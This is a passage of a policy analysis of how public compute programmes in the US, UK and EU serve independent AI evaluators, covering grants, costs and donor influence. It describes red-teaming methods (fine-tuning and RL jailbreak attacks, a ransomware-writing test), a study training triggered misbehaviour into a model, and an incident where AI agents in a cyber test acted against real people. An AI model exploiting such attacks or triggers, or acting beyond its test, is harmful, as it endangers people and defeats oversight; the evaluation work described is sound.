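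A newer "start-up" grant is faster, with a decision within two weeks. Applicants fill in an online form and may add a one-page document. The grant covers one machine or service for up to three months, with a cap on the amount. The organisers intend it for trial runs that help researchers estimate what a full project would need, although the grant might be enough for a small evaluation.

The programme does not pay for the research itself. The 2024 edition of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* told applicants to have existing funds to cover it.

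The duty to publish grant results helps evaluators because it would be hard to reconcile with the kind of secrecy METR accepted when it tested GPT-4. It is less helpful to an evaluator who discovers a prompt that makes a model write working ransomware. She would want to publish the success rate but withhold the prompt, and she should probably settle that with the programme before she starts.

### How much computing can she get?

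The 2024 guidance set no upper limit on requests. Typical award sizes are less clear, but the programme's training material gives a sense of scale. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) presents two example requests labelled "excellent". One asks for 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another type of processor for 200 training runs. A grant of that size would cover the search described earlier, in which 360 fine-tuning attacks on a 70-billion-parameter model take about 42,000 GPU-hours.

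The other request is for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens over a year, based on a monthly bill of $1,335. At the prices quoted in the example, however, 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens cost $1,375. Applicants have reason to check their arithmetic, since Michael and Middelkoop themselves list requests that don't follow from the stated calculations among the common faults in proposals.

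NVIDIA, the chip maker, has made larger awards from its own cloud. It describes a minimum of four DGX servers for at least a month, or about 23,000 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per server. Researchers don't have to share the machines.

Whether evaluators can run attacks on very large models also depends on the size of each machine. Dahan and colleagues list five federally supported systems with NVIDIA's H100 or the related Grace Hopper chips. Together they have 1,360 of these GPUs, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI. The two largest are Vista in Texas, with 608, and DeltaAI in Illinois, with 456. The other three have between 80 and 136 each.

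Fully fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 168 GPUs. If the American chips have as much memory as Isambard's, only Vista and DeltaAI are large enough. Fully fine-tuning Kimi K3 takes 468 GPUs, which is more than DeltaAI has and three-quarters of Vista. An operator with hundreds of other users has good reason to refuse such a request. Evaluators can still use the smaller machines to run Kimi K3 or to attack a 70-billion-parameter model, and many older GPUs are available for small models.

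### Evaluation has moved down the list of priorities

When NAIRR began, evaluators were close to being its intended users. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed testing and evaluation first among five research aims. Another aim was to make models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Medicine, the environment and education were secondary.

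| Call | Place of evaluation and safety | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| First call, early 2024 | Testing and evaluation come first among five aims | Up to 6 months |
| May 2024 | Safety, reliability, security and privacy together make up one of 13 focus areas | 12 months |
| September 2025 onwards | "Interpretability, security and trust" share one of six focus areas with scientific discovery | Up to 12 months |

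NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, the January 2024 launch announcement, had already promised a broader call that spring. The same administration issued both the announcement and the call, so politics does not explain the first change. The later change in wording came after a new administration took office. The focus areas no longer include the word "safety", and the guidance now refers to President Trump's AI Action Plan.

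Evaluators can still apply. Dahan and colleagues include "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" among their examples of suitable projects. Our evaluator could accurately describe her ransomware test as security research, and someone testing whether a model deceives its supervisors could describe the work as research on trust. But evaluators no longer have an advantage over other applicants. They compete with cancer researchers and climate modellers for the same GPUs, and reviewers score every proposal on how well it fits the focus areas.

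### What have evaluation projects found?

NSF counted more than 800 supported research projects by September 2026, but its announcement does not report how many of them tested AI models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects. Two tested AI systems, and a third provides tools for studying them. NSF chose these five to show the programme at its best, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

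Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output still looked normal. NSF reports that they uncovered a new security risk, in which the attacker targets the AI system rather than the software it writes. NSF's summary doesn't give a success rate or name the models.

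A group at Cornell University used a start-up grant for KnotGym, a simulated 3D environment in which an AI system looks at pictures of a rope and tries to tie, untie or reshape a knot. The group trained and tested several approaches, which did well at untying simple knots but got worse as the knots became more complex. The group presented the work at NeurIPS. KnotGym shows that a small grant can be enough for a proper capability evaluation, although testing whether a model can untie a knot doesn't require independence from a developer.

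The National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers study the internals of large open-weight models, also uses NAIRR resources and runs on DeltaAI. This may be NAIRR's most useful contribution to evaluators so far, because one grant can support many groups that never apply for computing time themselves.

None of the three projects checked a leading developer's claims about the safety of its own model. Brundage and colleagues had such checks in mind as a use of public computing in 2020. The public list of awards includes each project's title and abstract, so someone could count how many of the 800 projects made one.

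### Can an evaluator test a company with its own credits?

Donors matter most for closed models. NAIRR has been able to offer credits for GPT and Claude because the developers donated those credits. The donors attached different terms at the launch.

| Donor | What it promised | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
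| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Research and teaching at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects on climate change |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to models including OpenAI's | Broad, including tools for fairness, privacy and security |
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, of which $24 million was computing | General research |
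| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | General research |
| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | Subject to the models' licences |

OpenAI's gift is useful to evaluators. At the GPT-4o price in Michael and Middelkoop's example, the 50 million output tokens of the ransomware test would cost $750, so a million dollars would pay for about 1,300 such tests, excluding the cost of the prompts. Anthropic's offer covered only climate research, so in the pilot's first phase an evaluator could ask NAIRR for credits to test OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. Both companies were still on the programme's list of model providers in January 2026.

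An evaluator who receives OpenAI credits through NAIRR depends on the company less than one who asks for them directly. She doesn't need a contact there. Reviewers judge her proposal on published criteria, and if OpenAI refused it, the company would be turning down a project that a public programme had already approved. A company may also be more reluctant to punish a critic when NSF can see it. Because NAIRR pools support from several donors, a researcher who loses one donor's support can ask for another's.

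This last protection works well for GPUs but hardly at all for closed models. If Microsoft withdrew its cloud credits, an evaluator could run the same open-weight model on Vista, but she couldn't use donated access to Claude to finish a test of GPT if OpenAI withdrew its credits.

Every provider, including the donors, has a representative on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from the private partners, but only if they request only government-funded resources. So an evaluator who wants OpenAI's credits should expect OpenAI to know about her project before she begins. The company could learn which weakness she plans to look for and fix it, or add a filter for it, before the test. She can reduce this risk by leaving her test questions out of the proposal.

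It is unclear whether any donor has used its committee seat to block a test it didn't want. But an evaluator who worries about a company's reaction may never propose such a test, and the committee's decisions would not show that.

NAIRR also offers "deep partnerships", in which companies collaborate closely with selected researchers. These may suit a chemist who wants engineering help, but an evaluator studying the company itself would, like METR, have the problem of needing to stay on good terms with it.

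Nor does the published description of OpenAI's gift promise permission to jailbreak its models or protection from suspension.

Brundage and colleagues had warned that companies' donations were too unreliable to plan around. By September 2025 the programme listed NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause", without giving a reason, and all three were still paused in January 2026. The donors had committed to a two-year pilot, so they may have already provided everything they promised. Either way, an evaluator halfway through a series of tests could lose access.

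### Could the resource entrench large firms?

In 2021, before the pilot existed, AI Now and Data & Society, two American research institutes, warned that the resource could entrench large firms. This could happen even if no donor interfered with a test. If a national resource depends on commercial clouds, researchers build their methods around those companies' products, and public money spent on cloud services goes to firms that already dominate computing. The agency that runs the resource also becomes less willing to offend its suppliers.

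The size of the donations gives this worry some force. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) reports that the cloud company is contributing one million H100 GPU-hours, as much as the 1,360 federally supported H100-class GPUs could supply in a month of full-time use. NVIDIA and Microsoft are contributing computing worth $44 million in total, which would buy about 15 months of those GPUs' time at the hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour used earlier. The real figure could be quite different, because the companies may value their services at a higher price and Microsoft's credits can buy things other than GPU time. Still, the donations are far too large to count as a supplement to the public machines.

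Industry has also supported the resource politically. IBM said at the launch that it had endorsed the CREATE AI Act and advocated full funding. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) page lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, among the bill's supporters. This support does not prove that the resource serves companies at the public's expense, since they can have good reasons for it, such as a need for trained staff. But they would probably not lobby for a programme that they expected to weaken them.

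One reply is that the companies would have more power without NAIRR, because researchers would have to approach them one at a time, with no published criteria and no public machine to fall back on. Researchers must also publish their results, so competitors and critics can use what the donated computing produces. For evaluators, a better reply is that the resource has a fully public route. An evaluator who works with open-weight models can request only federal machines, hide her proposal from the private partners, and run her tests without needing anything from a developer. The 2021 warning is a weak objection to that kind of project. It applies much more to tests of closed models, where the only credits on offer come from the developer or its commercial partners.

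So the strength of the reply depends on how many public machines there are. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs involving state and local governments, universities, industry and philanthropy. If all the money went to machines, it would cover NSF's contribution to five like Nexus, but the hubs must also train people to use AI in science. NSF describes the purpose as scientific discovery and a skilled workforce, and its announcement does not lead with safety or testing. Because industry will take part, evaluators will have to ask who owns each hub's machines and who sees the proposals, as they do with NAIRR.

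NSF does not expect to keep up with the largest companies. Ellen Zegura, its acting head of computer science, said in 2026 that "NSF will be priced out of" some capabilities at the very highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants the agency to give many researchers access to the level just below. She argued that unless researchers are "in shooting distance" of the top, they have no way to take an idea from a first test to a large trial.

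Zegura's approach makes sense for most science, where a smaller model can often show whether an idea works. It suits evaluators less well because they cannot choose the size of the model they test. If an evaluator wants to know whether retraining makes Kimi K3 dangerous, attacking a model a tenth of its size gives only indirect evidence. Zegura's "next level down" would let the evaluator run Kimi K3 and study its answers, but full fine-tuning would need most of the largest system on NAIRR's list.

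## What do Isambard-AI and the European Union's supercomputers offer evaluators?

Fully fine-tuning Kimi K3 would take less than a tenth of the GPUs in Britain's Isambard-AI. The machine has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with a CPU, and draws about 5 MW. In November 2025 it ranked 11th on an international list of the most powerful supercomputers, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The university operates the machine and opened the full system to users in August 2025.

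Isambard-AI is the larger part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the British counterpart of NAIRR. The other part is Dawn, in Cambridge, which has around 1,000 Intel GPUs. In February 2026 the government told the House of Lords that AIRR was free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and smaller firms (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) write in *Isambard-AI*, their account of building the machine, that AI safety and trustworthiness became a priority for the resource because the government announced it shortly before the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The university had offered to host 3,000 GPUs, and the government asked for as many as 5 MW could power.

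They expected the machine to cost more than £300 million over five or six years, including electricity and staff. If every GPU ran all the time, that would be £1.05 to £1.26 per GPU-hour. The real figure must be higher, since some GPUs are always idle, but it could still be well below the hypothetical cloud price of $3 used earlier.

### Is the machine big enough?

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of the kind leading companies use to train models draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI. The estimate is rough because it relies on a Medium post and a consultancy's figures, but the gap in chip counts is also large. They describe 100,000 GPUs as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has some 550,000, about 100 times as many as Isambard-AI.

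They conclude that Britain is buying evaluation capacity, national models, talent and control over where it runs AI, but not parity with the frontier. They use "evaluation capacity" to mean the work of the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. They do not argue that Isambard-AI gives outside evaluators anything in particular.

The gap hardly matters for tests of open-weight models. Isambard-AI could run more than 200 copies of Kimi K3 at once, or fully fine-tune 11 copies. By the same memory calculation, it could fully fine-tune a single model of about 32 trillion parameters, more than eleven times the size of Kimi K3.

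The gap matters when an evaluator needs to build a model for comparison, as the *Deep Ignorance* team did. Isambard-AI could not train a frontier-scale model for this purpose in a reasonable time. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American export rules of January 2025, since withdrawn, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the training speed assumed earlier, the whole machine would need nearly six years to perform that many operations, and about a year and a half even at four times that speed.

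### Routes to GPU time

SETsquared's *Applications open for Bristol's Isambard-AI* (2025) announced two routes to small amounts of computing time in July 2025, Gateway and Rapid Access. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, offers far more time through the open-access route in its *AIRR compute opportunity*.

The UK government also runs a programme called Sovereign AI to support the country's own AI industry. The government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited proposals for one week that summer. A £500 million fund now backs British start-ups and gives them time on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

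| Route | Who may apply | GPU-hours | Subjects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | None in the announcement |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered micro, small and medium organisations | Up to 20,000 | None in the announcement |
| AI open access | UK-based researchers and AI developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million, over 6 or 12 months | Materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology, AI for scientific discovery |
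| Sovereign AI launch call (closed 7 July 2025) | UK-based groups in universities and public research bodies | No figure given; short projects | Fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, defence and national security |
| Sovereign AI fund | Start-ups that the fund backs | Up to 1 million | Fields that matter to national security or could transform people's lives |

A Gateway grant can be as large as the hypothetical one in the earlier examples, which is more than enough for the ransomware test. A full Rapid Access grant would be just enough for a small evaluation company to run 360 fine-tuning attacks on a trillion-parameter model, which together take about 19,000 GPU-hours, if the operator let it use 168 GPUs at once.

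Some university evaluations fall between the access routes. The same search on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 42,000 GPU-hours, which is too much for Gateway and too little for open access, and universities cannot use Rapid Access. The evaluator would have to divide the work to fit Gateway or make it a fifth larger to qualify for open access.

Open access covers the most demanding work. A search of 360 attacks on Kimi K3 would take about 62,000 GPU-hours. The largest grant would run about 160 GPUs continuously for a year. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would be worth $4.2 million, which is on the scale of the attack that Wallace and colleagues assumed. An outside group could use the grant to make the worst-case estimates for rival models that their study lacks.

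However, UKRI wants applicants to use AI for science. Its assessors judge how well each proposal fits six priority areas, and none of them is testing models for danger. "AI for scientific discovery" includes new algorithms and software tools, so an evaluator might describe her testing software that way, but she would be stretching the category. NAIRR's focus areas mention "security and trust", so she has a better claim on the American programme, though it has only a quarter as many suitable GPUs.

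The Sovereign AI launch call suited evaluators better. Testing whether a model helps people write ransomware could reasonably count as national security research, and studying how safeguards fail could count as fundamental AI research. However, the organisers wanted applicants who had already done frontier research on GPUs and lacked computing power rather than expertise. They accepted only universities and public research bodies, which excluded non-profit evaluators and evaluation companies. Evaluators would also have had to be ready to apply that week.

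Gateway and Rapid Access seem to be the easiest routes for evaluators, since SETsquared's announcement lists no subject restrictions for them. METR, which is in California, would presumably need a British organisation to lead its project.

Open-access awards include no money, so they don't pay for staff or data. A project leader at a university must hold a post at lecturer level or above, which means a doctoral student with an idea for an attack needs a senior colleague to apply.

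### Who decides, and how fast?

UKRI asks each open-access applicant to review up to five other proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline loses their own application. The best proposals get priority for computing time, and UKRI may choose between weaker ones partly by lottery. It separates reviewers into pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival.

This arrangement has a particular disadvantage for evaluators because the call is open to AI developers, and a developer's employee could read a plan to test that developer's model. Conflict-of-interest rules may prevent the most obvious cases. Evaluators would still be wise to leave their test questions out of the proposal, as they would be when applying for donated credits through NAIRR.

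The companies that supply the computing have less influence than NAIRR's donors. UKRI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) make the final decisions on open-access grants. The resource's industrial partners are mostly makers of chips and servers. UKRI names HPE, NVIDIA, Intel and Dell, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) added AMD in August. But at least one of these companies, NVIDIA, also develops open-weight models.

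The government, through UKRI and DSIT, may pause anyone's access to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs, though it promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. If a dangerous new model appeared, the government could use this power to free up compute for the AI Security Institute to test it. A pause could also interrupt an independent group halfway through a fine-tuning run.

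The application portal aims to get researchers from an idea to the machine in days or weeks, according to slides by Alam (2025). That would be much faster than NAIRR's main route, where an evaluator can wait more than three months. But it is a target from early 2025 rather than a measured waiting time, and a round of peer review is likely to take longer than a decision on a small grant.

Evaluators will also have to share the machine with developers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to build a national open-weight model, due in late 2026. Sovereign AI start-ups can receive up to a million GPU-hours each. Ten such awards would take about a fifth of the machine's annual capacity. The ministry that pays for Isambard-AI therefore has an interest in the success of some models an evaluator might want to test there.

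### What the AI Security Institute gets

The Institute is in a much stronger position than outside evaluators. In a policy paper on computing, the UK government promised guaranteed, dedicated computing for the Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. The Institute does not have to present its tests as drug discovery or wait for a call for applications to open.

A reserved share is especially valuable to evaluators because they cannot choose when developers release models. The promise's value depends on the share's size. With nine per cent of Isambard-AI's GPUs reserved for it, the Institute could fully fine-tune Kimi K3 whenever it wanted.

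The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) reports that the Institute uses the machine to understand "the risks and safety challenges associated with advanced AI systems". This description could cover tests of particular models, research on safety methods, or both.

Testing particular models would be close to the Institute's founding purpose. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that governments should provide external evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". It noted that most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them and outsiders could not verify the results. It promised that the Institute would examine both restricted and openly released systems, and Isambard-AI is best suited to the openly released ones.

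### Outside groups on the machine

Outside groups can also get access to Isambard-AI through the Institute. Geodesic Research, an AI safety research group, did so for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's co-authors works at the Institute and another at OpenAI. Kyle O'Brien had previously led the work on *Deep Ignorance*.

Developers face a problem when training data teaches a model something useful and something harmful at the same time. The team wanted the model to keep the useful part and show the harmful part only in a special situation. They proceeded in four steps.

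1. They took a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from NVIDIA that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They gave it a new word as the name of a special mode, and trained it on 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems misbehave only in that mode. They mixed in the same amount of ordinary text.
2. They trained the model to hold conversations, without mentioning the mode.
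3. They fine-tuned it on about 18,000 conversations containing risky financial, medical and sporting advice, and told it each time that the mode was on. In some versions the answers also had a harmless feature, such as being in German.
4. They tested the model without mentioning the mode.

The best-known danger in such an experiment is that a model trained to give bad advice starts misbehaving in unrelated ways, such as by expressing harmful goals. The method reduced this effect. In one version, the model averaged 17% across six tests of wider misbehaviour, compared with 41% for a model that saw the same instructions but not the invented documents. It gave risky advice on 21% of new questions, compared with 49% for the other model, and kept harmless habits such as answering in German.

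A much simpler method did at least as well. During fine-tuning, the team told another model in plain words that it was supposed to give harmful advice, then removed the instruction for the test. This model gave less risky advice than the one trained with the new method and showed about as much wider misbehaviour. The new method also did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Even on the 120-billion-parameter model, prompts that resembled the special mode brought back some of the bad behaviour.

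O'Brien and colleagues tested a training method rather than a company's claims about its product, but an evaluator would need the weights and a large machine to do the same kind of work. Fully training the 120-billion-parameter model takes at least 20 GPUs by the earlier rule of thumb, and the largest model needed at least 92 if they trained it the same way. They probably used a modest number of GPU-hours. The first two steps involve about 860 million tokens, which would take at most about 1,700 GPU-hours per model at the assumed speed, so a Gateway grant could cover those steps for five models.

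The project still depended on developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave it API credits. The team used language models to write the invented documents and grade the answers, and the credits probably paid for some of this. An evaluator could avoid relying on such credits by running an open-weight model as the grader on the same public machine. She would then have to check that it graded as accurately as a closed model, and her results might be harder to compare with those of groups that used one.

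Geodesic is one example, and it had a co-author at the Institute. An evaluator without such a connection may find this route harder to use than a published call.

Other work on Isambard-AI has come close to evaluation. *MoRFI* (2026), which tries to explain language models' behaviour by examining their internal activity, used the machine to analyse three open-weight models that had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Another project examines how to train secure AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and how easily somebody can corrupt them. BritLLM, led from University College London, builds open models for British needs and also measures how well other developers' models meet those needs, which is a form of independent evaluation, although it concerns usefulness more than danger.

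Most early projects on Isambard-AI were small. The University of Bristol reported in mid-2025 that almost 60 projects had shared about 100,000 GPU-hours on the first part of the machine since January, an average of about 1,700 each. The projects included AI safety research, but the university did not say how much of the time went to it.

UK AISI also supports outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which does not use Isambard-AI. The project offers cash for salaries and other expenses, credits for commercial cloud services and help from expert researchers, and applicants can be anywhere in the world. For many small groups this would be more useful than GPU-hours in Bristol, since staff are often the larger expense. The grants are for research on making AI systems follow people's intentions and keeping them under control, so a straightforward test of one company's model might not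 qualify.

Canada has a clearer example of researchers using public computing to attack safeguards. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning to find prompts that get around models' safeguards. The Canadian government funded the research through its AI safety institute's programme, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supplies computing to the country's researchers, provided the machines. The team attacked only open-weight models, and it published overall results but withheld the prompts that worked. Our evaluator would want the same compromise for her ransomware test.

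### Europe's shared supercomputers

The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. One of its machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. Fully fine-tuning Kimi K3 would take about 2% of JUPITER's chips. EuroHPC also supports AI Factories, centres that provide computing and technical help, largely to start-ups and smaller companies that want to build or use AI.

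Woodward and Rogoyski report that the EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories", run by European-led consortia. Each would have about 100,000 processors, roughly 18 times as many as Isambard-AI. They add that Europe would still have to import the chips and that its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's. Half of one per cent of a gigafactory would be enough for any of the attacks described so far. But the consortia will have their own models to train and customers to serve, so an evaluator would need a reserved share or a way to get access without competing with them.

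The EU's AI Act could also bring evaluators to these machines. Article 92 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may require a developer to provide access to its model through an API or other technical means. The article does not give the experts time on a supercomputer. They could test a closed model without one, but fine-tuning attacks on a large open-weight model would take many GPUs, which EuroHPC's machines could supply.

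This legal power and these machines do not mean that anyone evaluates models on EuroHPC systems today. METR already has a small contract with the AI Office. If the Office could arrange time on JUPITER for a contractor like METR, it would do for an evaluator what Britain's Institute did for Geodesic.

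## How far does public compute help when the model is closed?

A closed model runs only on machines its developer chooses, so an evaluator with a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI cannot use them to run GPT or Claude. She can use them only for supporting work, such as simulating a network for the model to attack, writing attacks, grading answers, or studying a similar open-weight model.

### What an evaluator misses with black-box access

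Outsiders who test closed models usually see only the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Guessing works badly for rare failures such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular trigger. Our evaluator could send all 50,000 of her ransomware requests without ever including the trigger.

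An independent evaluator also can't test the parts of a closed system separately. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocked the request before it reached the model. If it came from the filter, the model might still comply with a criminal who got past the filter.

Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An evaluator who uses an API sends the developer every question, so she can use a secret test only once unless the developer agrees not to keep or read the questions.

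Black-box tests can show that a failure exists by producing it, but they can't show that it doesn't exist without further assumptions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, although its builders had not planted a route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The successes show that the newer models can break in under that set-up, but Sol might also have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget. The Institute treats even its results for the newer models as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

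The table below shows the access each technique needs, following Casper and colleagues. Grey-box access gives evaluators some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. De facto white-box access lets them run any procedure on the model without copying its weights.

| Technique | Least access it needs |
|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Black-box |
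| Attacks worked out on another model, then tried on this one | Black-box |
| Searches guided by the model's token probabilities | Grey-box |
| Gradient-based attacks, study of internal activity, fine-tuning | De facto white-box |
| Copying the weights | White-box |
| Checks of training data, code and the developer's own test results | Information from the developer, in addition to any access to the model |

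With gradients, an evaluator can calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to bring the model closer to complying, instead of trying changes blindly. Internal access can also give her evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose she wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Without internal access, she can only compare its answers to people who call themselves conservative or liberal, and hope she picked revealing questions. Internal access also lets her train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the information it would need to pander. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a better classifier might succeed where hers failed.

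OpenAI's later experiment on gpt-oss-120b shows some of what evaluators lose when they can't fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning brought out expert-level answers to questions about biological threats that the model otherwise refused. If OpenAI had kept the weights closed, outsiders with ordinary API access would have seen only the refusals.

The argument against black-box testing is weaker for language models than for image models. Casper and colleagues concede that gradients are harder to use on text, and that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts written by people. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5, so outsiders can try a fine-tuning attack on a closed model if its developer allows it.

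Both sides of this argument have a stake in it. Three of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, a firm that tests models and would benefit from wider access. Google, which would have to provide such access, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

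### How much of the work can move to a public machine?

Zero Energy is a useful example because the Institute published what it cost to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its network as three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate, management and research use. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and individual machines have automated protection. The model starts on a Linux virtual machine without login details for the network, and succeeds if it recovers the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research group.

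Such a network runs on ordinary processors and hardly needs GPUs. Grading the result doesn't require a model, because the recovered password data is either right or wrong.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Multiplying these medians by the number of completed runs gives about $6,700 in model costs and 650 hours of network time. The true totals could be higher if a few runs were unusually long.

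The Institute took five months to design, build and secure the network, but the number of people involved is unclear. The table assumes three people at $10,000 a month each, and virtual machines that would rent for a total of $4 an hour.

| Item | Rough cost | Share | Could public compute cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time to build the network | $150,000 | 94% | No |
| Use of the closed models | $6,700 | 4% | No |
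| Virtual machines for the network | $2,600 | 2% | Yes, if the operator allows it |

These shares depend heavily on the assumptions, but staff would still be the largest cost if only one person had built the network. Once the network exists, testing another model is much cheaper. Twelve more runs would cost $2,000 to $5,100 for the model and $700 to $2,000 for the virtual machines. Public compute could cover the virtual machines, which are a little over a quarter of the running costs.

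The ransomware test needs more GPU time. An open-weight model on a public machine could write the 5,000 prompts, at perhaps 200 tokens each, and grade the 50,000 answers with a 300-token verdict on each. At the speed assumed earlier for a trillion-parameter model, and if the model reads ten times as fast as it writes, the prompts take about 2 GPU-hours and the grading about 47. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting that time would cost about $150. At the GPT-4o prices used earlier, the closed model's answers cost $750 and sending it the prompts costs another $50. Public compute could therefore cover about 16% of the total, and our evaluator would still have to pay the other $800.

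Grading on a public machine also lets an evaluator keep her marking method private from the closed model's developer, who still sees her questions. Developers can't suspend her grader either, but she still has to check its verdicts against human judgement.

Hosting a hacking test on a shared supercomputer is riskier. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until about 1 October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that before resuming, several Institute teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed the tests' design.

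A university that runs a supercomputer for hundreds of research groups has good reason to demand similar precautions or to refuse the test. A closed model also makes isolation harder, because the test has to communicate with the developer's servers while the agent's tools stay off the internet. Building and securing that one connection takes more staff time.

### Why API bills need money

Tests of agents use far more tokens than tests of single answers. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, more than all 50,000 answers in the ransomware test combined. If our evaluator ran five closed models 12 times each in ten networks like Zero Energy, the 600 runs would cost about $101,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run and $257,000 at GPT-6 Astra's. NAIRR's organisers offer a $16,000 token request as a good example, and that amount would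 pay for 95 runs at the lower price or 37 at the higher.

Testing models on hard mathematics is also expensive. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allowed $300 per problem in a fixed-budget run of its FrontierMath Erdős evaluation. At that rate, a hundred problems would cost $30,000. A full Gateway grant on Isambard-AI is worth the same amount at $3 per GPU-hour, but those GPU-hours couldn't pay for running even one of the problems on a closed model.

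Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the cost of running benchmarks on the most advanced models was growing 3- to 18-fold a year. At that rate, an evaluation that cost $10,000 one year would cost $30,000 to $180,000 the next.

The Zero Energy figures seem to show the opposite trend, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network for about 40% of what GPT-6 Astra cost. Both trends can hold. As models improve, a fixed test gets cheaper to run, but evaluators stop learning much from it about the newest models, so they need longer and harder tests. The Institute is already planning a new version of Zero Energy.

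A shortage of money can also make a model look safer than it is. The Institute noted that larger budgets might have improved the results. If our evaluator can afford only $50 per run, an agent that needs $168 of tokens to break into the network will run out of money before it succeeds, and she will record a failure. She should publish the spending limit with the result, so that readers don't take an unfinished attack as evidence that the network is secure or the model is weak.

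An evaluator can sometimes use GPU-hours to reduce an API bill. Suppose she wants to try 1,000 candidate attacks on each of her 500 ransomware requests. Those half a million attempts would cost about $8,000 on a closed model at the GPT-4o prices. She could instead run them on an open-weight model, using about 1,100 GPU-hours of a public grant. Sending only the ten best attacks per request to the closed model would then cost about $80. But this works only if attacks that succeed on the open model also succeed on the closed one.

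### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

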